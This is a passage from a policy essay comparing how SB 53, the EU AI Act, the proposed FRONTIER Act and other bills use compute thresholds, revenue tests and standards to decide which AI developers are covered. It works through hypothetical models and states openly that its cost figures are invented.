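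The frontier model passes the EU's threshold a fifth of the way through training, which its developer can predict when it reserves the chips. The developer also knows at that point that it will have no duties in California, even though it is about to sell one of the best models in the world.

The start-up with the distilled model knows its own compute but probably not the compute behind the larger model. According to CSIS, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a separate tier for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computing, but legislators later removed it. That tier would not have covered this start-up, which spent about $1 million if $10^{26}$ FLOP costs about $100 million, as Pistillo and Villalobos estimated.

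The fine-tuned model has the strangest result. Its total is

$$9 \times 10^{25} + 2 \times 10^{25} = 1.1 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

so it is a frontier model under SB 53. But a frontier developer must itself have used more than $10^{26}$ operations, on the most natural reading of the statute, and neither company did. California would then have a frontier model with no frontier developer, and nobody would have to publish a report on it. In the EU, the company stays below one third of the original compute ($3 \times 10^{25}$) and does not become the model's provider. If it could not find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff would fall to $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ and it would become one. Under the separate rules on high-risk systems, its recruitment product has duties either way.

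The virus model's training compute is 20 times the threshold of $10^{23}$ operations that President Biden's order set for models trained on biological sequence data, but no compute threshold now in force covers it. A capability test could identify the danger, but the firm has no safety policy and no law requires it to run the test.

The internal model is above every compute threshold. However, the EU's duties apply to providers that place models on the EU market, and it is unclear how far they cover a model that never leaves the laboratory. In California, the laboratory must send summaries of its risk assessments to the state. According to the text in AGORA, it may replace the three-month schedule for sending them with another reasonable one, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The laboratory does not have to issue a release report until it gives outsiders access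 to the model, so the public may never learn that the model exists.

A list of uses looks weak here because most of the cases involve catastrophic risk, but it works much better for small systems that make decisions about people. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) describes a risk-profiling algorithm that the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefits fraud, based on attributes such as dual nationality and income. The algorithm needed little computing power, and it led to unjust debt collection, family separations and suicides. A compute threshold low enough to cover it would cover nearly all software.

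### What rules and standards cost

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow analysed the choice between the two in economic terms. Lawmakers settle a rule's content in advance, while courts and regulators settle a standard's content case by case. A rule therefore usually costs more to write, and a standard costs more to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for the officials who judge them.

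If $F$ is the cost of writing a provision, $a$ the cost of applying it once and $n$ the number of times people apply it, the total is

$$\text{Cost} = F + n \times a$$

and a rule becomes cheaper than a standard once $n$ exceeds

$$n^{*} = \frac{F_{\text{rule}} - F_{\text{standard}}}{a_{\text{standard}} - a_{\text{rule}}}$$

Suppose 10,000 small AI firms only need to know that a safety law does not apply to them. Lawmakers could set a compute threshold or write that the law covers models that "could pose a catastrophic risk". Suppose also that the law covers ten frontier developers, and each has to choose safeguards for one model a year. Lawmakers could write a detailed rule listing the safeguards for every kind of model or require "appropriate" ones. All the figures in the table are invented.

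| | Writing | Applying once | Number of cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage by compute threshold | $2 million | $100 | 10,000 | $3 million |
| Coverage by "could pose a catastrophic risk" | $200,000 | $5,000 | 10,000 | $50.2 million |
| Detailed rule on safeguards | $30 million | $500,000 | 10 | $35 million |
| "Appropriate" safeguards | $1 million | $2 million | 10 | $21 million |

A rule on coverage becomes cheaper once there are 368 firms, while a rule on safeguards would become cheaper at 20 decisions a year. The safeguards rule costs more to write mostly because the cases it covers vary more. The small firms all have the same question, and one number answers it. The frontier developers have different models, customers and security problems, so whoever writes a rule on safeguards has to anticipate many situations, some of which may never arise.

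The $50.2 million probably understates the problem with a vague test of coverage, because many small firms would not pay $5,000 for legal advice. Some would guess that the law does not apply to them, and others would give up a harmless project. Kaplow argued that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can find out cheaply what a rule requires than when a court will decide later what a standard requires.

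These results suggest using a bright line to decide who the law covers and standards to decide what those developers must do. Thousands of firms can then check a number to confirm that the law doesn't apply to them, while a few developers with large legal and technical teams work out what "appropriate" means.

### Where a bright line outside and standards inside fail

The figures so far include the cost of using the law but not the cost of its mistakes. The compute threshold saves $47.2 million compared with the vague test, but it exempts the virus model. If that model has a 0.5% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, the expected loss is $50 million, so a standard that prevented the loss would be worth its extra cost.

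Lawmakers would do better to add a second number, though. Kaplow separated when lawmakers decide a law's content from how detailed the law is, so a rule can have several parts. If a $10^{23}$ threshold for biological sequence data cost another $2 million to write and $100 per firm to check, the total would rise from $3 million to $6 million, still far below $50.2 million. A second number works only for dangers that lawmakers have already identified. No one has a comparable number for the distilled model, because its abilities depend mostly on its teacher.

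The result inside the law can reverse, because it depends on the number of decisions rather than the number of companies, and on how quickly the subject changes. If each of the ten developers releases three models a year, they make 30 decisions, and the detailed rule costs $45 million against $61 million for the standard. But new training methods may make the rule obsolete. If officials have to write it twice in the same year, its cost rises to $75 million and the standard is cheaper again.

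Some questions within a law hardly change. Every developer needs to know how soon to report an incident, and "within 72 hours" takes less work to apply than "promptly". Lawmakers can therefore choose a rule or a standard for each duty separately. SB 53 sets deadlines for reports but leaves the choice of safeguards mostly to the developer.

The number of companies above the compute threshold also changes. If cheaper computing brings in 100 developers with one decision each, requiring "appropriate" safeguards costs $201 million and the detailed rule costs $80 million. Lawmakers could raise the threshold, but that would exclude more of the efficient frontier models. They could also keep the threshold and reserve the expensive duties for larger companies, as the American laws do.

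### Sequences in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act

SB 53, already in force, puts four tests in order. The AGORA text has them in several different provisions, but a developer would go through them roughly like this:

1. Compute: has it trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than $10^{26}$ operations?
2. Size: did it and its affiliates have more than $500 million in revenue last year?
3. Capability: does the model reach any of the thresholds for dangerous abilities in the developer's own framework?
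4. Safeguards: what protection does the framework call for at that level?

The order keeps costs down, because almost every firm stops at the compute test and never has to pay for the later ones.

SB 53 specifies safeguards in much less detail than coverage. The legislature wrote in its findings that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but findings do not create duties. A large developer has to follow the framework it writes, so it largely decides what is proportionate.

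The pending FRONTIER Act uses a similar order with more steps. In the July 2026 U.S. House text, the compute threshold is again $10^{26}$. A frontier developer is "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" if those figures were above $5 billion and at least $10 billion. A Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks, but developers would still identify their own capability thresholds. For a very large developer, a licensed outside organisation would then assess whether the safeguards were good enough.

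The bill's test for this is close to a proportionality clause. Safeguards must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $5 billion and a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. Its expected loss is $1 billion, so it passes. A $1 million safeguard might halve that loss, but the test, read literally, would not require it. The British standard that Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred would, because the safeguard's cost is tiny compared with the $500 million reduction in expected loss.

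The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes a further step after these tests, in which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 days, though the Secretary could renew the final order with a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. This is a standard that an official applies to one model at a time, which suits a rare and varied problem.

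The bill would also do more than SB 53 about the internal model, because loss of control would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack if the models involved were above $10^{26}$.

The July text would have barred states from adding their own requirements on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the bill by December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that neither the revised version nor two rival bills would override stronger state laws. One of the rivals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require a company to get government approval before releasing an advanced model.

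A law can also use one test for everything. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal that covers any model above $10^{26}$ operations. The model's developer would have to hand over code, training data and model weights if the government asked. Because the proposal has no size test, a start-up with a model at $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ operations would have the same duties as the largest laboratory.

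### "And" tests and "or" tests

A sequence of coverage tests works as an "and" test if a company must pass all of them before a duty applies. Each extra test can only remove companies from the law's coverage. In an "or" test, passing any one is enough, so each extra test can only add companies.

Suppose that a legislature has three tests, each of which identifies 90% of dangerous models and wrongly includes 2% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. If a model must meet all three, the law covers

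$$0.9^3 \approx 73\%$$

of the dangerous models and almost no harmless ones. If one is enough, it covers $1 - 0.1^3 = 99.9\%$ of the dangerous models, but also $1 - 0.98^3 \approx 5.9\%$ of the harmless ones, or 588 out of 10,000. In practice the errors are not independent, because rich companies tend to train the largest models. A compute test and a revenue test therefore both miss the virus model, and joining them with "or" does not help.

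The next table shows which of the five cases would pass some existing and invented tests. It covers only the numerical tests and the Commission's power to designate models, not other conditions on who has duties.

| Test | Frontier model | Distilled model | Fine-tuned model | Virus model | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, upper tier: $10^{26}$ operations and $500 million in revenue | No | No | No | No | Yes |
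| Invented: the same two tests joined by "or" | Yes | No | Probably | No | Yes |
| Michigan's HB 4668: $100 million spent in a year and $5 million on one model | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| EU: $10^{25}$ FLOP or designation | Yes | Possible | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Invented: $10^{26}$ operations, or $100 million a year on AI, or $10^{23}$ on biological sequences | Yes | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |

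SB 53's "and" test misses the frontier model because the model falls below one of the test's two thresholds. Replacing "and" with "or" would cover the model, but it would also cover any company with $500 million in revenue, such as a supermarket chain, whether or not it develops AI. An "or" test works only if each part identifies the right kind of company by itself, which spending on AI does better than total revenue.

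Michigan's bill covers the frontier model without using a compute threshold. It still requires both a large total budget and an expensive individual model, and the company with the fine-tuned model doesn't meet the first requirement. By the same estimate of training costs, that company spent about $20 million on computing for the model, but it spent only $40 million on AI in the whole year.

The FRONTIER Act would leave the frontier model out, since its size tests apply only after a developer has passed $10^{26}$. The Act also requires a developer to meet both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that spends $1.5 billion a year on research would spend $4.5 billion in 36 months, well above the bill's figure for a large developer. But if it has no revenue, it stays in the lowest tier and needs no safety framework or audit.

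The revenue test is hard to reconcile with the reason one supporter gave for the bill. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Franklin praised the bill for tying coverage to large investments in AI research and development, so that it would not burden start-ups and smaller innovators. The $1 billion spending test already protects those companies, so the revenue test mainly protects a company that has spent $1 billion but does not yet have much revenue.

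The 36-month period also delays the point at which a growing company counts as large. A company that spends $50 million, $150 million and then $700 million in successive years has a three-year total of $900 million, so it is not yet large. SB 53's revenue test covers only the previous year, so it tracks rapid growth more closely.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce official raise its compute and size thresholds but not lower them. Yet the official would have to set them at the level that best covers dangerous models and developers, and to consider improvements in algorithms, which are mainly a reason to lower the compute threshold. If the official decided that the frontier model was dangerous, only Congress could bring it under the bill's ordinary duties. The emergency power would not cover it either, because that power also applies only to frontier models as the bill defines them.

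Adding more "or" tests would cover the virus model only if lawmakers gave biology its own threshold. The distilled model is harder to cover, because a compute threshold of $10^{24}$ would also include many ordinary models, and a size test would have to include tiny companies. Van der Geest recommends combining compute thresholds with capability evaluations and assessments of a system's effects on people. If lawmakers require a capability test only for models above the compute threshold, no one has to test the distilled model. If they instead cover any model with a dangerous test result, someone first has to decide which of the many small models to test.

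The EU leaves that choice to the Commission, which can designate models. If the Commission used this power here, the start-up might have to pay for a systemic-risk assessment after signing up its customers.
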